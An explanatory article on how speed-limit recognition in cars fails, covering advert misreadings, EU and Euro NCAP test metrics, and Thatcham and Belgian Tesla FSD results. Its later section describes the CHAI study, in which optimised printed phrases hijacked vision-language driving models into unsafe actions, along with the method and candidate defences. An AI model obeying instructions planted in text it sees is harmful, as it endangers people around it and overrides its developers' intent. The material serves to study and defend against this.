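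Valeo says its software concentrates on signs on the right-hand side of the road, partly to avoid reading adverts. Developers rarely say such things publicly, and the statement confirms that adverts are a practical concern. But the software cannot ignore the left side entirely, because in Germany the sign marking the end of a town is often there. Many adverts are also on the right.

### The 90% rule

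A car must also pass a road test of 400 km, or at least 300 km if the result has settled by then. The result is the distance-based accuracy, the share of the distance driven with the correct limit:

TP_D = (d_correct / d_total) × 100%

The car must score at least 90% overall and at least 80% on each of three road types: urban roads, other ordinary roads, and motorways or similar roads. Each type makes up at least a quarter of the route, and at least 15% of the distance is driven in darkness. The manufacturer, the laboratory and the approval authority agree on the route beforehand.

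Brief errors have little effect on this measure. If a car reads a false limit from an advert and corrects itself after 200 metres, it loses 0.05 percentage points over 400 km. It could do this 200 times in that distance and still score 90%, as long as the errors were spread across the road types. With automatic speed control, each error could make the car brake.

When testing a car for approval, the laboratory may leave out an error caused by a stationary sign that does not apply but appears in a "very realistic or life-like manner". This exception probably covers a billboard with a picture of a speed limit sign, but probably not a number on a lottery ball. It does not cover a disc on a moving lorry, because the disc is not stationary. The exception keeps a car from failing approval because of one unusual poster, but it also excludes some of the errors that are hardest for a camera to avoid.

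None of the tests checks whether the car ignores a false sign beside the road. The rules can also make a false limit last longer. If a system cannot normally determine the speed limit when the car sets off, for instance from a map, it must keep the last limit even after the car is switched off and on again. If the camera mistakes a poster for a speed limit sign just before the driver parks, the false limit could still be in place the next morning.

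### Thatcham's tests by distance and by event

Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tests cars and rates them for insurers, drove three cars for just over 4,500 miles and published the results in June 2026. It measured how often the cars displayed the correct speed limit, both over the distance driven and at each change of limit. Auto Express's *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* gives the figures for all three cars.

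The gap between the two measures depends on how long each error lasts. Suppose a car drives 400 km and the limit changes 100 times. The car gets 25 of the changes wrong and displays the wrong limit for 1.4 km each time, or 35 km in total. Its score is then about 91% by distance and 75% by event. If each error lasted only 400 metres, the score by distance would rise to 97.5%, while the score by event would stay at 75%.

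The last column of the table gives the same calculation for Thatcham's results, assuming that the limit changes 100 times in 400 km and that every error begins at one of these changes. The actual lengths may differ.

| Car | Correct by distance | Correct by event | Average length of an error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% | 1.4 km |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% | 0.5 km |
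| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% | 0.7 km |

Auto Express writes that the MG displayed the wrong limit "one in four times". This is true of changes of limit, when the driver most needs the display. By distance, the display was wrong for only about 9% of the journey.

Neither measure accounts for the size of the errors. Yousif Al-Ani, an engineer at Thatcham, told Auto Express that the Tesla's errors were usually 10 mph too high or too low, while the BMW's were much larger. If cruise control adopts the misread limit, the BMW's rarer errors could be more dangerous.

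The Tesla had difficulty with electronic signs, and in the countryside, where its map was less accurate. Thatcham's published figures show that wrong limits are common, but they do not separate errors caused by adverts from those caused by old maps, missed signs or signs for other roads.

The three systems make up about 10% of those in new cars, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*. The tests also took place in Britain, so they do not show whether the MG would pass an EU approval test on a different route.

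### What a list of legal limits can catch

All three cars displayed limits that do not exist in Britain, including 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph. Al-Ani, quoted in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026), suggests that cars should filter out any reading that is not a recognised limit in the country.

Limits on British public roads normally run from 20 to 70 mph in steps of ten. A car with this list would reject all four numbers and keep the previous limit, wherever the numbers came from, as long as its classifier has a label for "5" and does not have to assign a different one. A 5 may well come from a real sign in a private car park. OKDIARIO, a Spanish news site, describes a Citroën C5 Aircross that continued to show 5 mph for more than three miles after leaving such a car park.

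A false 50 would pass on both a 30 mph street and a 70 mph motorway, because 50 mph is a legal limit and could be genuine at motorway roadworks. The list therefore removes absurd numbers but not plausible ones, such as a 30 or 50 in an advert.

A list of valid limits can also block a real one if it is out of date. Colleagues of the Auto.cz journalists found that a new Fiat Panda and a new Audi Q7 ignored the 150 km/h limit on part of the Czech D3 motorway. The cars' data dated from when the country's highest limit was 130, so they could not display anything higher. The same article reports that other cars displayed 140 or even 200 km/h where nobody may drive that fast, which an up-to-date list would prevent. EU rules require carmakers to provide free data updates for seven years, at least once a year for maps.

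A stricter check would set a maximum for each type of road. This would reject a 50 on a British street with a normal limit of 30, and the 100 from the Prague bus. It should rarely conflict with roadworks signs, because they nearly always lower the limit. A minimum would be riskier, because a very low limit on a motorway may be there to protect road workers. To reject a false 50 on a motorway, the car needs other evidence, such as the surface around the number.

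### Euro NCAP counts false changes too

Euro NCAP, the organisation behind Europe's best-known car safety ratings, added an event-based measure in 2026. According to Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026), its two formulas are:

KPI_Distance = D_correct / D_total

KPI_Event = E_correct / E_total

*D* is a distance and *E* a number of events. The car gets two points if it exceeds 80% by distance and two more if it reaches the threshold for events. The protocol gives that threshold as "> 80 -10%", which is unclear. It may mean 80% with a tolerance of ten percentage points, in which case a car could pass with just over 70%.

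The definition of an event matters more for adverts than the threshold. A change in the real limit is an event, and the display must change within two seconds before or after it. Any change on the display is also an event, even if the real limit stays the same. If the display changes because the car read a 50 from an advert, this counts as an error.

Suppose a car drives 400 km and correctly displays all 100 speed limit changes, but also mistakes ten adverts for speed limit signs and displays each false limit for 200 metres. The table shows how it would score.

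| Measure | Correct | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance | 398 of 400 km | 99.5% |
| Changes in the real limit only | 100 of 100 | 100% |
| Euro NCAP events, if each false reading counts once | 100 of 110 | 91% |
| Euro NCAP events, if the return to the right limit also counts | 100 of 120 | 83% |

The second row corresponds to Thatcham's method as Auto Express describes it. A false reading that appears and disappears between two changes of limit would not affect the result. The last row is possible because the display changes twice, to the false limit and back, and the protocol does not specify how to count the second change. Euro NCAP's measure is the only one of the three that clearly penalises brief false readings.

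Euro NCAP's tests are also longer than before. Autocar reports that the earlier method used a drive of about 60 miles and rated the speed assistance of both the MG ZS and the BMW 5 Series as "adequate". Thatcham later found a gap of 16 percentage points by event between the MG and the BMW i5, which is closely related to the 5 Series. The new route covers at least 2,000 km in three to five countries. At least 60% of it is on motorways or similar roads and no more than 10% is in towns, so the cars may pass relatively few shop signs and posters.

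The points could also encourage carmakers to automate before they improve accuracy. The two accuracy scores are worth four points together, while a cruise control that takes its speed from the recognised limit is worth eight. It gets all eight whether or not it asks the driver to confirm a new limit, so the protocol doesn't reward the more cautious design.

### Drivers who switch ISA off

Al-Ani told Auto Express that errors like the MG's are "exactly why people are turning the speed-limit assist off". He would like approval to require a score of at least 90% by event, which only the BMW reached. Thatcham has not published how many drivers switch ISA off.

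If half of the 25 false limits in the 400 km example are too low, a driver travelling at the real limit gets a false warning about every 32 km, or roughly every half hour on ordinary roads. Drivers can switch ISA off, but EU rules require it to come back on each time they start the car. Drivers who switch it off also lose the correct warnings, so false readings can reduce safety even if the car never brakes.

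Carmakers have to report how much of the time or distance ISA is on or off, and how often drivers obey or override the perceived limit. National authorities must pass the totals to the Commission at least every six months for two years from July 2024. Carmakers do not have to report how often the perceived limit was wrong, so an override could mean that the driver was speeding or that the car had misread an advert.

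The Commission was supposed to assess by 31 December 2025 how well the different kinds of ISA feedback perform. Neither Auto Express nor Autocar mentions the assessment in its coverage of Thatcham's call for tougher rules, and it is unclear whether the Commission has published one.

Sources disagree about when ISA became compulsory in Britain. Autocar and Awan both report that new cars in the UK have had to have it since 2024. According to OKDIARIO, the British government only confirmed on 16 July 2026 that it would require ISA and 17 other safety technologies, and had not yet settled the legislation or the dates. OKDIARIO is a secondary source, but it refers to the government's official response. If OKDIARIO is right, ISA was not yet compulsory in Great Britain when Thatcham tested the cars. The cars probably had it because carmakers sell much the same models there as in the EU.

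### A Tesla that read 30 and displayed 50

A car can also read a sign correctly and then display a different limit. A Belgian group that campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists found this when it tested Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, in July 2026 (Johanna.be, *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse*, 2026).

The group drove a new Model 3 for about 400 km over three days. The main part of the test covered 29 stretches of road with a 30 km/h limit in the Brussels region. The car exceeded the limit on 16 of them (55%). The group's summary and several news reports give an average speed of 44 km/h on these stretches. Auto.cz's *Letní test FSD v Belgii ukázal problémy s dodržováním rychlostního limitu* explains that this is the average of the highest speeds on the 16 stretches where the car was too fast, so the average speed over all 29 must have been lower.

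According to Autoblog.nl's *Tesla FSD rijdt continu te hard in België*, the Tesla's screen often showed briefly that the car had recognised the 30 sign. A few seconds later, without passing another sign, the car displayed a limit of 50 and adjusted its speed to match. The displayed limit was wrong on about 90% of the stretches. A Citroën C3 with ordinary sign recognition drove the same routes and read every sign correctly, so the signs were probably not the problem.

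The driver's settings do not explain the speeding either, because the group had set the permitted offset above the limit to zero and switched off the Contextual Max Speed function.

Tesla has not explained the error. The software may have given more weight to a map or a general rule for towns than to the camera reading. In the EU's sign catalogue, the sign at the entrance to a Belgian town normally means 50 km/h for cars, though a system that can determine the region may use 30. But under the catalogue, a car should display 30 after a 30-zone sign. If the Tesla replaced that 30 with a general limit of 50, it did the opposite of what is intended in recital 4. A system that overrides camera readings so easily might be less likely to follow a number on an advert, but it would be dangerous at roadworks.

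The result is from one car with one version of the software, and the group chose places that matter most to pedestrians and cyclists, so it cannot be compared directly with the Model Y's score of nearly 98% in Britain. Still, the two results show how a system could have a high average score over thousands of miles and yet fail on nearly every street of a certain type.

The car had similar trouble in other low-speed areas. It exceeded the limit in five of 12 residential zones with a limit of 20 km/h. On six cycle streets, where cars may not overtake cyclists, it never displayed the correct limit and tried several times to overtake. The group also found that the car generally drove cautiously and considerately around pedestrians and cyclists.

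### The regulators' replies and the delayed EU vote

Johanna.be sent its report to RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority that approved FSD in April 2026, and to the Flemish transport ministry, which had accepted that approval. The group asked both to reconsider. RDW replied that it would take the report into account in its monitoring but needed a thorough evaluation before drawing any conclusion, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla’s Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026). RDW reports in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* that it had carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own.

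A spokesperson for the Flemish ministry called FSD "a learning system" that adapts over time, and said the driver "remains 100% responsible". Neither reply contradicts the measurements. Driver responsibility is also a weaker answer than usual here, because the screen showed the wrong limit. A driver who missed the 30 sign would have had little reason to intervene.

Tesla did not respond to questions about the test. Earlier in September, it had published a study which concluded that cars using FSD do not speed excessively and drive at the same speed as the traffic around them. This is compatible with the Belgian results, because if most drivers do 44 in a 30 zone, a car that matches them breaks the limit too.

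Tesla has also asked for permission to let FSD sometimes exceed the detected limit to suit the surrounding traffic, according to *Article 39*, the company's web page about its request for exemptions from EU rules. New Mobility News' *Flanders allows Tesla’s FSD Supervised on public roads (update)* (2026) reports that the Swedish transport agency was "quite surprised" that the system could exceed posted limits and thought it should not be allowed to.

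Johanna.be published its results on 24 September, before an EU vote that was expected on 6 October but did not take place. *Tesla repousse encore l'arrivée de son FSD dans l'Union européenne* (Loupia, 2026) reported that the committee had set aside only 25 minutes for further discussion. The EU postponed the next meeting from 1 December to 15 December without giving a reason, according to dpa-AFX's *EU Delays Vote On Tesla's Assisted Driving System To December 15* (2026).

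EU-wide approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the population. By late November, about a dozen had recognised the Dutch approval individually. They include the Czech Republic, whose transport ministry had listed compliance with speed limits among its open questions in June. In Europe, Tesla now calls the system Tesla Assisted Driving, after regulators objected that the old name could mislead drivers.

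## Printed words obeyed by driving models that read language

A vision-language model can read any text in view and use it to decide what the car does next, so a printed sentence can act as an instruction even if it looks nothing like a road sign. A speed assistance system only turns signs into numbers, so misreading an advert can only give the car a wrong speed limit.

The main evidence is *CHAI* (2025), short for "command hijacking against embodied AI", in which Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues used short printed phrases to make experimental driving models choose unsafe actions. There is no known case of this happening in a production car.

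### From naming a sign to choosing an action

Unlike a closed-set classifier, a vision-language model writes its answer in words. Burbano and colleagues express this as

y = f_l(f_v(I₁, …, I_N), f_t(p))

Here *I₁* to *I_N* are the camera images and *p* is the developer's written question or instruction. The vision encoder *f_v* and the tokenizer *f_t* convert them into a common numerical form. The language model *f_l* processes both together and writes the answer *y*. Words on a poster enter through the images and the developer's words enter through *p*, but this design has no marker to show that only the developer's words are instructions.

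The danger of misleading text depends on what the model's output controls. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists models that produce a description of the scene together with control commands or a path for the car. The benchmark in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026) has the model LLaVA write only the name of a sign, then compares it with a list of names. Misleading text could cause a wrong name in that test, but it could not make a car turn.

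### Street photos and a small robot car

Burbano and colleagues based their driving test on DriveLM, an experimental system that asks a model a series of questions about images from six cameras, three facing forwards and three backwards. The answers lead to an action such as braking or turning left. The researchers used two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller, openly available InternVL2.5 8B, without training either for driving.

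The images came from nuScenes, a public collection of photos taken from a car in city traffic. The researchers chose scenes in which a wrong command could cause a collision, such as a car waiting while pedestrians cross. They ran each unaltered scene 11 times and treated the most common answer as the normal one. They then added a sign digitally and counted how often the model chose the action they wanted.

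A second language model suggested phrases for the sign and received feedback on which ones worked. A program then searched for the combination of phrase and colours that worked best across several photos. On the photos used in this search, the signs succeeded 81.8% of the time with GPT-4o and 54.7% with InternVL.

The researchers ran the physical test with a small robot car in a university corridor. Another robot blocked its path, so the car should have stopped. They printed the signs on paper and put them either on the other robot or beside the path. The table shows how often each model chose the unsafe action, including on street photos that were not used in the search.

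| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New street photos | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the robot ahead | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign beside the path | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The effect on GPT-4o is large in every row. InternVL's results are harder to interpret because it often chose the researchers' target action without any sign. On new street photos, the sign added only 18 percentage points, so most of InternVL's 51.3% may be due to the model's general unreliability.

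The robot figures appear to count the model's answers to photos from the robot's camera, not actual crashes. They are good evidence that the signs still work when printed and seen in different light and from different angles, but weaker evidence that they would work on a full-size car, which would approach much faster and have other sensors.

GPT-4o's explanations suggest that it had detected the danger. In one example, it described the robot ahead, read the sign and noted that moving forward could cause a collision. It then recommended moving forward because it treated the sign as evidence that this was safe.

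The study also tested drones in computer-generated scenes. With GPT-4o, the signs made a drone misidentify a car as a police car in 92.0% of cases and choose an unsafe roof for landing in 72.8%. In a continuous flight simulation, a sign diverted the drone to the unsafe roof in 92% of runs. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) gives 81.8% for driving, which matches the paper's results tables, but its figures of 95.5% for the police car task and 68.1% for landing do not.

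All these results are for an attacker who can test signs on the same model beforehand and knows the instructions its developer gave it. An ordinary advertiser has no reason to run such tests or find out the instructions.

### Wording, colour and language

The choice of words mattered more than the look of the sign. To separate the two effects, Burbano and colleagues considered only the cases where they wanted the car to drive on. With GPT-4o, phrases from their search succeeded 66% of the time in plain colours, compared with 58% for a randomly chosen phrase from the same list in optimised colours. Optimising both raised the rate to 84%.

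Colour could still change the result in an individual case. In one street scene, GPT-4o ignored a sign telling the car to go but obeyed the same words in different colours, and the researchers do not know why. It is therefore difficult to declare a phrase harmless after testing it on one poster, because the next may use a different design.

Signs in Chinese, in Spanish and in a mixture of Spanish and English also made GPT-4o choose a left turn across a pedestrian crossing. A person who could not read the sign might not realise that it contained an instruction. The results are single examples without success rates, so they show that other languages can work but not how often.

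In another example, the scene contained a real stop sign, and GPT-4o recommended stopping. When the researchers added their own sign, it recommended turning left. A model can therefore follow a printed phrase instead of a real sign nearby. The researchers also tested artificial rain, but only in the drone scenes.

### Written labels and newer models

An earlier form of this problem appeared in CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with text, which Goh, Olah and colleagues studied in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021). OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* describes how dollar signs on a picture of a dog made CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. CLIP also classified an apple with a handwritten "iPod" label as an iPod, as The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* reports. OpenAI called these errors typographic attacks and noted that they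 required only pen and paper.

Newer models resist such labels better, but not uniformly. For *SCAM* (2025), Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues photographed objects beside sticky notes with unrelated words, including traffic terms. They covered the writing in a second set of the same 1,162 photos. Each larger model had to choose between the object's name and the word on the note.

| Model | Correct with the word covered | Correct with the word visible |
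| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% |
| LLaVA, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| LLaVA, 7 billion parameters | 97.5% | 58.4% |

Both LLaVA models use the same version of CLIP as their vision encoder, and that encoder by itself scored only 33.9% with the word visible. A larger language model can therefore compensate for some of the encoder's weakness. But the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 did worse than the 4-billion one, so a larger model isn't always better.

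GPT-4o lost less than three points in this test, yet it followed the printed signs in most of the CHAI driving scenes. The word "taxi" on a clock is irrelevant to what the object is, whereas a sign about where to drive seems relevant to a driving decision. Westerhoff and colleagues also used ordinary handwriting, while the CHAI signs came from a search for signs that worked. Good results with mislabelled objects are therefore weak evidence that a model will ignore printed signs when driving.

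Some models have the opposite fault and ignore text they should follow. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, used image editing and robot manipulation tasks to test whether seven models followed helpful text in images and ignored misleading text. GPT-5 read the text well but usually left it out of its plans, even when it was a useful warning. Ignoring text protects a car from adverts but could also make it drive past a "Road Closed" sign. None of the three studies tested models released in 2026.

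### What a car gains by reading

A fixed list of signs becomes impractical when plates limit which vehicles a sign applies to or when it applies. Suppose a country has 12 speed limits, five vehicle categories and ten common time restrictions. Since a sign may also have no vehicle or time restriction, the list would need 12 × 6 × 11 = 792 labels, with training images for each. A model that reads "school days only" or "trucks 60" could interpret a new combination without needing a separate label for it.

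Current models often misunderstand complicated signs. *SignReasoner* (2026) tested general-purpose models without extra training. The best, InternVL3-78B, scored 68.0% at describing signs and 63.6% at setting out their structure. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL scored 48.3% and 38.0%. A model small enough for a car may therefore be much worse at understanding complicated signs while still being able to read adverts.

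A model that can read words may still fail to recognise simple symbols. *LMAD* (2025), which presents a driving model tested on DriveLM scenes, notes that vision-language models still struggle with special signs such as "no entry". An ordinary classifier can learn such a sign from examples, so a car could use one for standard signs and use a language model only to read the plates beneath them.

People recognise official signs partly by their lettering and layout. According to *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026), the usual tests of text in images check whether a model reads the words correctly, not whether it perceives how they look. A high score therefore does not show that a model can tell a road authority's sign from an advert with the same words.

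Adverts and private signs sometimes contain directions. Chang and colleagues give the example of a parking sign whose direction is irrelevant to the car's route. Nobody appears to have measured how often driving models follow such signs by accident, or tested the models on a real roadside billboard.

### Separating text that a model reads from instructions it follows

Some defences make the vision encoder less sensitive to text. *Dyslexify* (2025) found that information about written words appears abruptly in the second half of CLIP's layers. Attention heads combine details from different parts of an image, and the method switches off those that carry this information. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) adjusted similar components and also improved answers from larger vision-language models when misleading text was present.

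In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) present a newer version that finds these components without labelled examples. Across five versions of CLIP, it improved object recognition under misleading text by up to 46.9% and lowered general accuracy by up to 1%. That loss is small for object recognition, but suppressing all text in a driving model would also remove its ability to read "school days only".

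*Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes a more flexible encoder that can be instructed in writing to represent either the object or the text. Instructing it to ignore text made it more resistant to misleading labels. A car could use the object setting to find pedestrians and the text setting only on confirmed road signs. This would depend on the sign detector, which might still mistake a billboard for a road sign.

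Chang and colleagues separate reading from deciding. Their defence uses three calls to a model:

1. The first call lists all text and symbols in the image without acting on them.
2. The second compares this list with the user's instruction and safety rules, and labels the text helpful or misleading.
3. The third plans an action. It follows the text if the label is "helpful" and the user's instruction if the label is "misleading".

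In an image-editing test with GPT-4o, a filter that removed any instruction or warning it found in an image blocked every misleading instruction but also every helpful one. The three-step method let through at most 5.3% of the misleading instructions for any type of attack, and kept 81% to 100% of the helpful ones.

The driving evidence consists of only two edited street scenes. In one, a billboard advert showed a direction and an arrow. The unprotected model turned, while the protected one continued straight ahead as instructed. In the other, the unprotected model drove on despite a "Road Closed" sign, while the protected one stopped. A car needs to ignore adverts and obey road signs, but two examples cannot establish how reliably the method distinguishes between them.

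The separation is also incomplete. The first call passes the words in the image to the second as text, and the researchers found that some misleading text still worked this way. If the second call wrongly labels an advert helpful, the third follows the advert instead of the user's instruction. Making three calls also adds delay. If each took half a second, a car at 50 km/h would travel 21 metres before the system had a plan, compared with seven for a single call.

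A stricter approach is to limit how text can affect the car's driving. The roadworks recogniser in *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* reads both ordinary and LED signs, but passes on only a plausible speed limit. A written instruction to turn would have no effect. A false but plausible speed limit could still get through, and the design cannot respond to an unexpected written warning.

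Burbano and colleagues reject a general ban on reading because a person directing traffic may hold up a handwritten sign that a car should obey. Requiring proof of who wrote an instruction could work in a household with known users, but not on a public street. The researchers argue that the system has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate to the situation, though they did not build or test such a defence.

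### Production cars

In February 2026, a source at a self-driving company told The Drive that no vision-language model had yet controlled a production car on its own. Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, does not name the source or the company. The statement does not rule out production cars in which such a model advises another system.

Mobileye told Ismail that the attack would matter only if one vision-language-action model handled everything from sensing to control. Its design combines several models with separate safety rules. When deciding whether to brake, for example, it can compare the camera, radar and lidar and follow the majority. That should stop a car from obeying a printed phrase that sends it towards pedestrians, because radar and lidar would detect the pedestrians. This comparison would help less against a false speed limit or a wrong turn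 into an empty street, because radar and lidar may detect nothing in the way.

Mobileye also collects data on how other cars behave. If those cars ignore a new sign, its system gives that sign less weight, but this cannot help the first cars that pass a new billboard.
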